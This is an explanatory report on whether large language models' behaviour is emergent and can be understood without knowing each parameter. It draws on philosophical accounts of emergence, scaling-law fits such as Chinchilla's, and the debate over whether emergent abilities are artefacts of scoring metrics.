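# Emergent properties of very large language models, and whether their behaviour can be understood without knowing each parameter

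## What a parameter is, and the argument that we need not know each one

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Most of what distinguishes one model from another is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set by an automatic training process. No single number is recognisable as knowledge of French or the ability to repair software. Many writers conclude that a model's behaviour is "emergent", roughly a property of the whole and of none of its parts, and that people can understand it without knowing each parameter, as a doctor can understand a patient without a list of the patient's atoms.

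### A network with eight parameters

Language models belong to a family of programs called neural networks, and a very small member of the family fits on one line. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and it computes the rule "exactly one of the two is 1":

f = relu(x1 + x2) − 2 relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

The function relu leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. The formula describes two units. Each unit multiplies both inputs by a weight (all four weights are 1), adds a constant (0 for the first unit, −1 for the second) and applies relu. The output is the first unit's result multiplied by 1, plus the second's multiplied by −2. Saved as a file, this model would be eight numbers: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2.

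| x1 | x2 | relu(x1 + x2) | relu(x1 + x2 − 1) | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 2 × 0 = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 |

The eight numbers in the file are the parameters, and they stay the same in every row. The numbers in the two relu columns are activations, which the network computes again for each input. Units that work in parallel on the same inputs form a layer, and the output step forms a second layer on top of the first.

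The table also shows how the network works. One unit counts the inputs that are on. The other stays at 0 until both inputs are on, and then the −2 cancels the count.

The rule depends on how the eight numbers combine, and no single number contains it. Five of them are 1. Changing the −2 to −1 turns "exactly one" into "at least one", but the −2 does not produce the rule on its own. If it stays in place and the output weight of the counting unit drops from 1 to 0, the four outputs become 0, 0, 0 and −2, which is a different rule. The rule doesn't require a −2 either, since the network relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1) gives the same four answers as the original without one.

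### Training and loss

A person chose the weights above, but in practice training finds them by reducing a measure of error called the loss. Suppose the same network has its last weight wrongly set to −1, and the loss is the square of the gap between the output and the right answer. On the input (1, 1) the output is 2 − 1 = 1, the right answer is 0, and the loss is 1. By calculus, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is 2, so lowering the weight lowers the loss. A step of one-tenth of the slope moves the weight to −1.2, and the loss falls to 0.64. After twenty such steps the weight is about −1.99. The other three inputs don't change this weight, because the unit it multiplies is at 0 for all of them.

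Real training changes all the parameters together. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the parameters start as random numbers, and that a procedure called backpropagation adjusts them to make the network more likely to turn inputs into the desired outputs. Programmers write this procedure, but trained models pick up facts such as "apples grow on trees" without anyone writing them in. After training, the billions or trillions of parameters still look random when printed out.

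### From text to the next token

A language model repeats these operations on a far larger scale. For example, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the dimensions of A.X K2, a model from the South Korean government's "sovereign AI" project.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A.X K2 has a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens. For each token in the text, the model looks up a row of 7,168 numbers in a table. That table alone contains about 1.17 billion parameters (163,840 × 7,168).

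The rows then pass through 61 layers. Each layer takes in a list of 7,168 numbers per token and outputs another list of the same length. A component called attention first mixes into each token's list some information from the tokens before it. How much information comes from each earlier token depends on the text, so those proportions are activations too. A second component, the feed-forward network, then works on each token's list separately, using the same kind of multiplying, adding and bending as the two-unit example. Counting only the lists that leave each layer, the model produces 437,248 activations per token.

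After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The software picks either the most likely token or one at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again. A model writes an essay by repeating this process thousands of times.

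The loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In the three-candidate case, the loss is 0.41 if the most likely token comes next and 2.41 if the least likely one does. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* reprints a text in which Amazon reports an average loss of 0.1559 per byte of computer code (a byte is about one character) for the base version of its model Ergo. That is equivalent to giving every correct byte a probability of about 86 per cent. After this stage, developers usually train the model further on instructions and tasks, which adjusts the parameters again.

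### How large current models are

The largest models that anyone may download now have between one and three trillion parameters. Mistral's Large 4, released in late October, has 1 trillion (Stanciuc, 2026), while the model it replaced had 675 billion (Mistral, 2025). Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion, and its successor has about 3 trillion, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

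These totals overstate how much of a model is used at any moment. Most large models now use a design called mixture of experts, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward networks ("experts") and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, an older and smaller model. It has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so only 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters take part in processing a token (its active count). The six idle experts account for the other 34 billion, so each expert has about 5.7 billion parameters across all the layers, and the parts that every token passes through have a little under 2 billion. The computer must still hold all 47 billion in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

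Newer models are much sparser. A.X K2 uses 8 of its 256 routed experts for each token, plus one that it uses for every token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives its active parameter count as 104 billion, spread over 93 layers.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* |
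| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0% | eTeknix |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% | Mistral |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |

So in a current model, most parameters are unused for most tokens. Similarly, the −2 in the tiny network affects the output for only one of the four inputs.

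### Knowing a parameter's value and knowing what it does

"Knowing a parameter" can mean two things. One is knowing its value, which for an open model requires only a download. The most precise version of Ergo is a 2.22-terabyte file, with about two bytes for each parameter. Anyone with the disk space can look up any number in it. Reading them all at one per second would take about 35,000 years, but a computer can search the file. For closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, only the developer has the values.

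The other is knowing what the parameter does. A person who sees only "1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2" knows every value in the small network but may not know that it computes "exactly one of two". To know what the −2 does, they have to know which unit it multiplies, when that unit is above 0, and what else goes into the output. They can then predict the effect of a change, for instance that replacing the −2 with −1 would make the network compute "at least one".

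Developers know the value of every parameter in their own models, but they still have to test a finished model to find out what it can do. CSET describes the specifics of a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed". The dispute is therefore about whether we need to know what each parameter does, since neither side proposes to learn anything by reading the values one after another.

### The argument in premises

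With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. No single parameter has the behaviour.
2. The behaviour cannot be predicted from individual parameters.
3. People understand other systems with vast numbers of parts, such as bodies made of atoms, without knowing each part.
4. So people can understand a language model at the level of its behaviour.

Premise 1 is about where the behaviour resides. In the eight-parameter network, for example, the rule resides in how the numbers are arranged, not in any single number.

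Premise 2 can mean that nobody can predict the behaviour by inspecting parameters one at a time or, more strongly, that nobody can predict it even from all the parameters together. Only the weaker claim is true of the small network, where no single number reveals the rule but all eight, with the formula that connects them, yield the complete table. CSET holds that the internal properties of neural networks are hard to predict by looking at their individual parameters, and adds in a footnote that this means very difficult, not necessarily impossible. How difficult prediction must be for the argument to work depends on the conclusion a writer wants to draw.

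Premise 3 is an analogy, stated well in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). This guest commentary argues against mechanistic interpretability, a research programme that tries to explain a model's behaviour by identifying the computations inside it. The commentary points out that meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, biologists do not start from subatomic particles, and few psychologists try to explain a person's conduct by adding up the contribution of each neuron. Researchers in these fields work with higher-level patterns and statistics, and the commentary recommends that AI researchers do the same. The analogy holds only if language models resemble weather, organisms and minds in whatever respect makes the higher-level approach succeed for them.

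The conclusion, too, comes in different strengths, which writers do not always keep apart.

The most modest version is that people can understand a model at the level of its behaviour, by finding regularities in what it does and using them to predict what it will do next. This version hardly depends on premises 1 and 2, because it could be true even if somebody worked out the function of every weight.

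A stronger claim is that such understanding is sufficient for our purposes, but whether it is depends on the purpose. Amazon reports that Ergo sorted a weekend's worth of customer support email, and a firm that wants this kind of help may need to know only how often the model gets it right. Amazon also warns that an agent able to run commands can delete files or expose credentials. A security officer who must rule that out, even in untested situations, has a harder question to answer. The position in AI Frontiers is close to the stronger claim: higher-level analysis is "often enough to understand or predict" the behaviour of complex systems, and safety work can advance a long way without a mechanistic account.

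The boldest version of this view is that behavioural understanding is the only kind available. The commentary argues for something close to this, based on the size of the models. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind has to fit into about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a compression of more than a billion to one. If a summary that short captured what the model does, the commentary reasons, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who made a similar point in 2018 about programs that recognise pedestrians. If there had been simple rules for the task, he said, someone would have solved it long before. The commentary hedges its argument with "may" and "seems unlikely", and does not call a lower-level explanation impossible.

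The boldest version of the argument requires the stronger reading of premise 2. It also requires showing that no useful description lies between the single weight and the visible behaviour, which AI Frontiers does not claim. Researchers using the method it favours, representation engineering, look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and alter those patterns to change what the model does. The patterns are at a higher level than the single parameter, but they are still inside the model, and a person who studied only the model's answers would never see them.

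## What "emergent" means

In the loosest sense of "emergent", a whole has a property that none of its parts has. Premise 1 of the argument, that no single parameter has the behaviour, uses this sense. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, sets it aside because nearly everything qualifies, including file cabinets, decks of cards and XOR gates. The eight-parameter network computes the same rule as an XOR gate, so it qualifies too, although it is easy to understand.

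Machine-learning researchers mostly use "emergent" for an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack (scale emergence). *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) points out that this usage assumes nothing about the mechanism inside the model. Physicists and philosophers have stricter definitions. Four of these definitions are relevant to the argument, and they differ even on whether some ordinary cases count as emergent.

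### Anderson and broken symmetry

The best-known scientific statement of the idea is *More Is Different*, by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that one set of fundamental laws governs all matter, including minds and bodies, but he denied that a scientist who knew those laws could build up the rest of science from them. He wrote that psychology is not applied biology, and biology is not applied chemistry.

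His account of how a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind rests on broken symmetry. In an iron magnet, for example, each atom acts as a tiny magnet and tends to line up with its neighbours. The physical laws are the same in every direction. In hot iron the atoms point every way, so their magnetism averages to zero. When the iron cools enough, the atoms line up in one shared direction, which the laws do not determine. A handful of atoms could not keep that direction for long, because random jostling would soon turn them all. In a large piece of iron, so many atoms almost never turn together, so the direction lasts and becomes a property of the whole. We can then describe the iron's magnetism by that one direction, without listing the direction of every atom.

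Anderson's examples, which Psych Safety's *More Is Different* summarises, include crystals and superconductors. In each, a very large number of particles settles into a state less symmetrical than the laws governing the particles.

Magnetism could still follow from the behaviour of atoms. *Fifty years of 'More is different'* gives Anderson's view as the claim that "we cannot infer" chemistry from physics. Here "cannot" could mean either that the inference is too hard for anyone to carry out or that no such inference exists.

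### Strong emergence

The second reading is strong emergence. Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the level below.

The philosopher C. D. Broad defended a view of this kind in the 1920s. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925), he contrasted it with "Pure Mechanism", which he thought a set of particles attracting one another by gravity illustrated almost perfectly. One law gives the pull between any two particles, and one rule (add up the pulls) gives the effect of any number of them, so someone who understands two particles can work out what a million will do. Broad thought nature might also contain laws that apply only at certain levels of organisation and that nobody could work out in this way. If it does, he argued in *The Mind and its Place in Nature* (1925), scientists should admit it.

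Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. He thinks chemistry, biology and economics would all follow from a complete list of the physical facts together with the facts about consciousness.

Others doubt that there are any cases. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and notes that its recent defenders all cite the same two scientists, in papers then about 25 years old. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, pose a dilemma. A supposedly accurate theory of the parts makes predictions about any collection of them. If those predictions are right, the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts. If they are wrong, the theory was wrong or incomplete from the start.

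The second possibility is conceivable for a brain, since physicists mostly test their theories on small numbers of particles, but it is much less plausible for a language model. Anyone who has the weights, the program and the input can calculate every activation and every probability, and a computer does this each time the model runs. If the software picks a token at random, the random number counts as another input. Even the largest model only repeats the operations of the eight-parameter network, so it is about as close to Pure Mechanism as Broad's gravitating particles are.

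A language model's words would follow from its weights even if the model were conscious and facts about its experience did not follow from them. A defender of strong emergence could raise that possibility as an objection, but Chalmers himself separates emergent qualities from emergent behaviour, and the argument about language models concerns behaviour.

Carroll and Parola offer the defender another option, augmented emergence, in which extra variables with no counterpart among the parts affect those parts only in certain large arrangements. Experiments on a few parts would therefore never detect them. In a language model, this would mean that chips running a large enough network produce results that differ from the correct arithmetic. An engineer could check for this by recalculating single steps in isolation, but nobody has a reason to expect a mismatch beyond ordinary rounding. Carroll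 and Parola find the idea more natural where the parts are themselves complex, such as cells or people, whereas a weight is just one number.

Nobody could deduce from the weights alone that a model's sentence about Canada is true, because its truth also depends on facts about Canada. Someone who had those facts as well as the weights could make the deduction, so appealing to meaning does not help the defender's case.

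### Weak emergence

On Bedau's alternative definition, a state of a system is weakly emergent if it can still be derived from the rule that governs the parts and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation". The external conditions are the starting state and any later input or random event. Simulating means applying the rule step by step until the time in question.

He illustrates this with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were.

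A glider is a pattern of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Following one cycle is enough to predict that after 4,000 steps the glider will be 1,000 cells further along, provided it meets nothing on the way. The R pentomino also starts with five live cells, but it spreads irregularly and throws off debris and gliders. There is no known way to tell whether it will grow for ever except by running it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

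So the final size of the R pentomino is weakly emergent, but the path of a lone glider is not, even though the glider is a common example of emergence. Whether a random starting pattern will soon produce a glider is usually weakly emergent too.

Bedau intends this as a fact about the system. He argues that even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection from Wilson (2013) and others that the definition can only describe the limits of our knowledge. The objection has some force in particular cases, because Bedau knows of no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut. There is a proof for the general case. Conway showed that Life patterns can work as a universal computer, so no single method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down.

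Chalmers uses "weak emergence" differently, for a phenomenon that is unexpected given the principles of the level below. By his definition, a glider could be emergent for a beginner but not for an experienced player. In the rest of this report, "weak emergence" has Bedau's meaning.

Weak emergence gives the argument only limited support. A weakly emergent property is derivable by definition, which rules out the stronger reading of premise 2, that nobody could predict the behaviour even from all the parameters together. Weak emergence also doesn't guarantee that there is anything simple to learn at the higher level, though sometimes there is. Bedau describes running Life from many random starting patterns and counting how often a glider soon appears, which yields a small statistical law. But nobody has a comparable law for the detailed growth of the R pentomino, and anyone who wants to know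 what it does at step 700 has to run it.

### Coarse-graining and effective theories

Understanding a system at its own level requires a theory stated at that level. Carroll and Parola define emergence as the existence of such a theory, and they test for it by comparing two calculations. The first applies the detailed laws to all the parts and then summarises the result. The second summarises the starting state (coarse-graining) and then applies a law that mentions only the summary variables. If both give the same answer, at least approximately and within some stated range of conditions, the higher-level theory emerges from the lower-level one.

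Suppose equal amounts of helium at 300 and 400 kelvin mix in an insulated container. Following every atom through its collisions and averaging their energies at the end gives a final temperature of 350 kelvin. Averaging 300 and 400 gives the same result, because collisions pass energy between atoms without changing the total, and the temperature of a gas like helium, measured in kelvin, is proportional to the average energy of its atoms.

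The averaging rule is a small effective theory. The two temperatures screen off the speeds of the individual atoms, so once the temperatures and the amounts are known, a complete list of speeds would add nothing to the prediction of 350.

Most ways of discarding information about a system leave too little to predict its behaviour. Carroll and Parola point out that a person who keeps the positions of particles but discards their momenta can't predict where any of them will go. When a particular summary does allow prediction, that is therefore a substantial fact about the system, whether or not anyone finds it surprising. Instead of surprise, they measure the length of the shortest recipe for turning the detailed state into the summary. For temperature or pressure, the recipe is a brief formula, and they call the emergence "direct". For a glider, the recipe is hardly shorter than a list of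 the cells that make it up, and they call the emergence "incompressible".

### The five conditions for language models

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, apply this approach to language models. In their view the word typically fits when at least some of these conditions hold:

1. Scaling: adding more parts produces a new internal organisation, which permits a simpler description. Enough molecules, for instance, behave as a fluid.
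2. Criticality: the system reorganises rapidly or abruptly as some quantity changes, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation has its own description.
3. Compression: the system forms compressed representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. Novel bases: the system acquires a new set of building blocks, an internal "alphabet" in which it encodes regularities.
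5. Generalisation: capabilities that arose from one task help to solve different ones.

A sudden rise in a test score does not by itself meet any of these criteria. Even criticality requires a new organisation as well as a jump. An ability that surprised its developers does not qualify on that basis either, because models learn from so much text that hardly anyone can say what should be surprising. Krakauer and colleagues want anyone who calls an ability emergent to identify summary variables inside the network that explain or predict it. Once those variables are known, the individual weights and activations should add no further information about the ability.

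One of their candidates is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers who trained it found that its activations represented the state of the board. The board is a good summary variable for this task because many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the position and whose turn it is are enough to determine which moves are legal. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious, because another study described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics" and they consider the evidence that the network relies on its board representation to be weak.

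Under the definition of Krakauer and colleagues, nobody can know that a model's behaviour is emergent until someone has looked inside the model. That makes it awkward to cite emergence as a reason for not looking inside, as people often do. Whoever looks needs to find only a small number of summary variables, not the function of every weight.

### The definitions applied to the same cases

| Case | Broken symmetry | Strong emergence | Weak emergence | Coarse-graining |
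|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of a gas | No | No | No | Yes |
| Path of a lone glider | No | No | No | Yes |
| A glider appearing from a random start | No | No | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Only as a frequency |
| A pocket calculator's addition | No | No | No | Yes, by design |
| A language model's addition | Not shown | No evident support | Depends on whether a shortcut exists | Depends on what is inside |

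Temperature is a textbook case of coarse-graining, but it fails Bedau's test because the energy of an isolated gas stays constant, so tomorrow's temperature can be predicted without simulating the atoms. It also involves no broken symmetry, since a gas is much the same in every direction. The glider moves in one direction under a rule that favours none, but that direction comes from its starting pattern, whereas Anderson was concerned with what very large collections settle into.

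Opinion is divided on whether a calculator's behaviour is emergent. A calculator holds each digit as a set of voltages, and any voltage within a certain range counts as the same value. Someone who knows the digits can predict the display by adding column by column, without knowing the exact voltages, so the digits screen off the voltages. Krakauer and colleagues concede that every engineered system must screen off irrelevant detail in this way, but they call a calculator's functions engineered rather than emergent because designers aimed at them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* avoids the problem by leaving out artifacts.

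Language models fall between the calculator and the gas. No engineer designed the method a model uses to add, but training pushed it towards correct answers. In notes from 1990, Chalmers took neural networks as a core example of emergence because simple units combine in simple ways to do something complex. Krakauer and colleagues are more doubtful, because training adjusts every weight individually. They group language models with brains and economies, as systems that draw their structure from a complex environment ("knowledge-in" emergence). They would hardly call an ability emergent if training had in effect programmed it into the model.

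The evidence they cite on addition comes from older models. On three-digit sums, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. The rise resembles a phase transition such as freezing, but freezing water involves changing one quantity, its temperature, while increasing a model's "scale" changes many interdependent ones. It also isn't clear that abilities have distinct phases.

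The scores are also weak evidence of which method the model uses. There are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a model with 175 billion parameters would have room to store every answer. It might instead use a mix of tricks that each work for some pairs, or something like the school method of carrying digits. Coarse-graining would clearly work only in the last case.

If a researcher established from the weights that a model uses the school method, they could derive its answers without running it. The model's addition would then be emergent in the sense of Krakauer and colleagues, and therefore not weakly emergent. The argument in premises tends to conflate these two senses. "Nobody can work it out from the parts" describes weak emergence, while "so we can understand it at its own level" requires an effective theory. The R pentomino shows that a system can be weakly emergent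 without offering an effective theory.

### Whether the word explains anything

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Futility of Emergence*, argues that calling something emergent usually explains nothing. He writes that the term, taken literally, covers everything larger than a quark. Someone who learns that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon" can make no new predictions, though they may feel they have learned something. He compares the word to "magic" and suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence to see whether any information is lost.

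*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that "consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" conveys more than "consciousness is a phenomenon". That is right, but it conveys only slightly more. The word "emergent" adds that the property arises from interactions among simpler things that lack it, which nobody disputed about language models.

Yudkowsky's own essay contains a better reply. He objects to the noun "emergence" but accepts the verb when "X emerges from Y" introduces a specific model of the mechanism. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) similarly proposes measuring quantities such as information flow and causal strength, to make the term testable science rather than rhetoric. The summary variables that Krakauer and colleagues ask for would meet Yudkowsky's condition.

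Calling a model's ability to add "emergent" predicts nothing about how it will handle a sum such as 147 + 238. Suppose a researcher claims instead that a certain pattern of activations records whether the units column produced a carry, and that the model uses this record to work out the tens digit. In this sum, 7 + 8 produces a carry, and the correct answer is 385. If the claim is right, switching the pattern to "no carry" while the model is working should change its answer to 375. If the answer stays at 385, that is evidence against the claim.

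## Whether new abilities can be predicted as models grow

Predicting what a model will be able to do before it is built is different from predicting a finished model's behaviour from its parameters. Developers must extrapolate from smaller models because the new one has no weights yet, while someone with a finished model's weights could, in principle, calculate what it will do. Extrapolation works very well for the loss and much less well for particular abilities. People often defend premise 2, that nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its parameters, by citing abilities that surprised developers when they built larger models, but those developers were extrapolating from smaller models.

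### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the losses they reached:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in training, and the other five letters on the right are fitted constants. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training. Because the terms are added, making the model larger without training it on more text leaves the third term unchanged.

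The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of the dots in a chart, and refitted the formula. They found that the original paper had rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the third term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. They also found, and the original team later confirmed, that the fitting software had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them.

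| Constants | E | A | a | B | b | Predicted loss for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.937 |
| Published, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.921 |
| Corrected | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.974 |

Chinchilla is a model that Hoffmann's team trained to test their conclusions. It has 70 billion parameters, and its training text ran to 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the calculation is:

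L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(70 billion)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 trillion)^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Doubling both the parameters and the tokens would take about four times as much computing and lower the loss to about 1.940. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct next token would rise from 13.9 to 14.4 per cent. Under the formula, the limit for a model of unlimited size with unlimited training is about 16.2 per cent.

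The same formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla should therefore be the better model, with a quarter of the parameters and similar training compute. It did outperform Gopher on a large range of tasks, although it was about four times the size of any model used to fit the formula.

The corrected constants imply that developers should use about 20 training tokens per parameter, rather than the roughly 70 implied by the original constants. Chinchilla used the lower ratio, and Hoffmann's two other methods supported it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), a later re-analysis, also found the practical guidance robust.

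This formula is an effective theory in the sense of the previous section. It predicts a property of the whole model from two summary variables, N and D, and no individual weight appears in it. But its constants depend on the training text and how the software splits it into tokens, so they don't automatically transfer to another developer's models.

### Abilities that appeared with scale

We can predict a model's loss without knowing what the model will be able to do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) illustrated this in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* with the three-digit sums mentioned earlier. Across larger and larger versions of GPT-3, a family of models OpenAI described in 2020, scores on these sums rose from under 1 per cent to 8 and then 80 per cent.

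Ganguli and colleagues explain how this can happen by comparing it to the weather, where individual days vary much more than seasonal averages. The loss is an average over a wide range of text, and any one ability affects only a small part of that text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is part of the answer to a sum, and the model's probability for those tokens rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The model goes from mostly failing at arithmetic to mostly succeeding, but its average loss falls by only 0.000015.

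*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave scale emergence its standard definition and collected dozens of examples. Typically, performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above it. One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which has broadly the same design, later beat chance once it was scaled to 540 billion parameters, so the design was not to blame.

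These results are old and involve modest abilities, but they remain useful because researchers still disagree about how to interpret them.

Wei and colleagues warned that the size at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of the ability. In their list of examples, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers after seeing a few examples in its prompt. When other researchers trained models to write out the intermediate steps, doing so began to help with eight-digit sums at 40 million parameters, over 4,000 times fewer. The 175-billion figure therefore applies to one family of models and one way of testing them.

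### The choice of measure

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. For example, a task might have a 10-token answer and give credit only if all 10 tokens are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

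| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 10 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The last column falls steadily as the model improves, while the middle column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true score of 0.1 per cent has about a 90 per cent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, which would make it look as if it had no ability at all.

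The same reasoning makes GPT-3's results on sums look less dramatic. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, which is a simplification, the scores of under 1, 8 and 80 per cent mean that the models got each digit right less than 22, about 43 and about 93 per cent of the time. That is still a large improvement, but the ability no longer seems to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict marking but generated many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that many of the claimed examples came from, and found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed abilities appeared under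 just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only when the option the model rates most probable in a multiple-choice question is correct. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

In an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says more cautiously that some earlier claims appear to be mirages, and it explicitly does not deny that language models can have emergent abilities.

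The criticism is right about much of the early evidence, but a jump can still matter even if another score makes it look smooth. Someone who needs a correct sum, or a program that runs, has little use for an answer with 9 of its 10 tokens right. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make this point about policy in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, where the outcome that matters may itself be all or nothing. A forecaster who can predict p for a larger model can also predict p^10, but they must first measure p in smaller models, which requires knowing in advance which task to test.

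*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly treats emergence as a property of a particular series of models together with a particular measurement. Two researchers can then agree that performance on addition jumps under one score and rises smoothly under another. Researchers still dispute whether some abilities jump under every reasonable score.

### Thresholds in the loss

New abilities were hard to predict partly because researchers plotted them against model size, which is a poor guide to ability. LLaMA-13B, trained on more and better-filtered text, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models by their loss. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same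 mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese called C-Eval, and two sets of mathematical word problems, one in English and one in Chinese.

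Du and colleagues scored MMLU and C-Eval again with two continuous measures to check whether harsh scoring had produced the threshold. The probability that the model gave to the right option showed the same threshold. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It began to improve before the threshold, which seems to support the sceptics.

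However, a model can improve its Brier score without learning any of the answers. Suppose a model always gives one of four options a probability of 100 per cent and is right a quarter of the time. It scores 1.5 on average. If it instead gives each option 25 per cent, its score improves to 0.75, though it is no better at picking the right answer. Du and colleagues found that their models did no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. Snell and colleagues also found that results on MMLU and a common-sense test still showed emergence when scored by probability. So the choice of measure doesn't explain every case.

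These studies found that scores stay flat as models grow, then start to rise gradually rather than all at once. A forecaster who has only models from the flat part of the curve still cannot predict the rise.

The loss formula can convert a threshold of this kind into a model size. For example, if an ability appeared at a loss of 1.95 on Chinchilla's training text, a developer using 20 tokens per parameter would need about 110 billion parameters to reach that loss, according to the corrected constants. But someone first has to find the threshold by training a model to a lower loss. Du and colleagues also point out that one developer's threshold doesn't apply to another's models, because losses on different training texts are not comparable.

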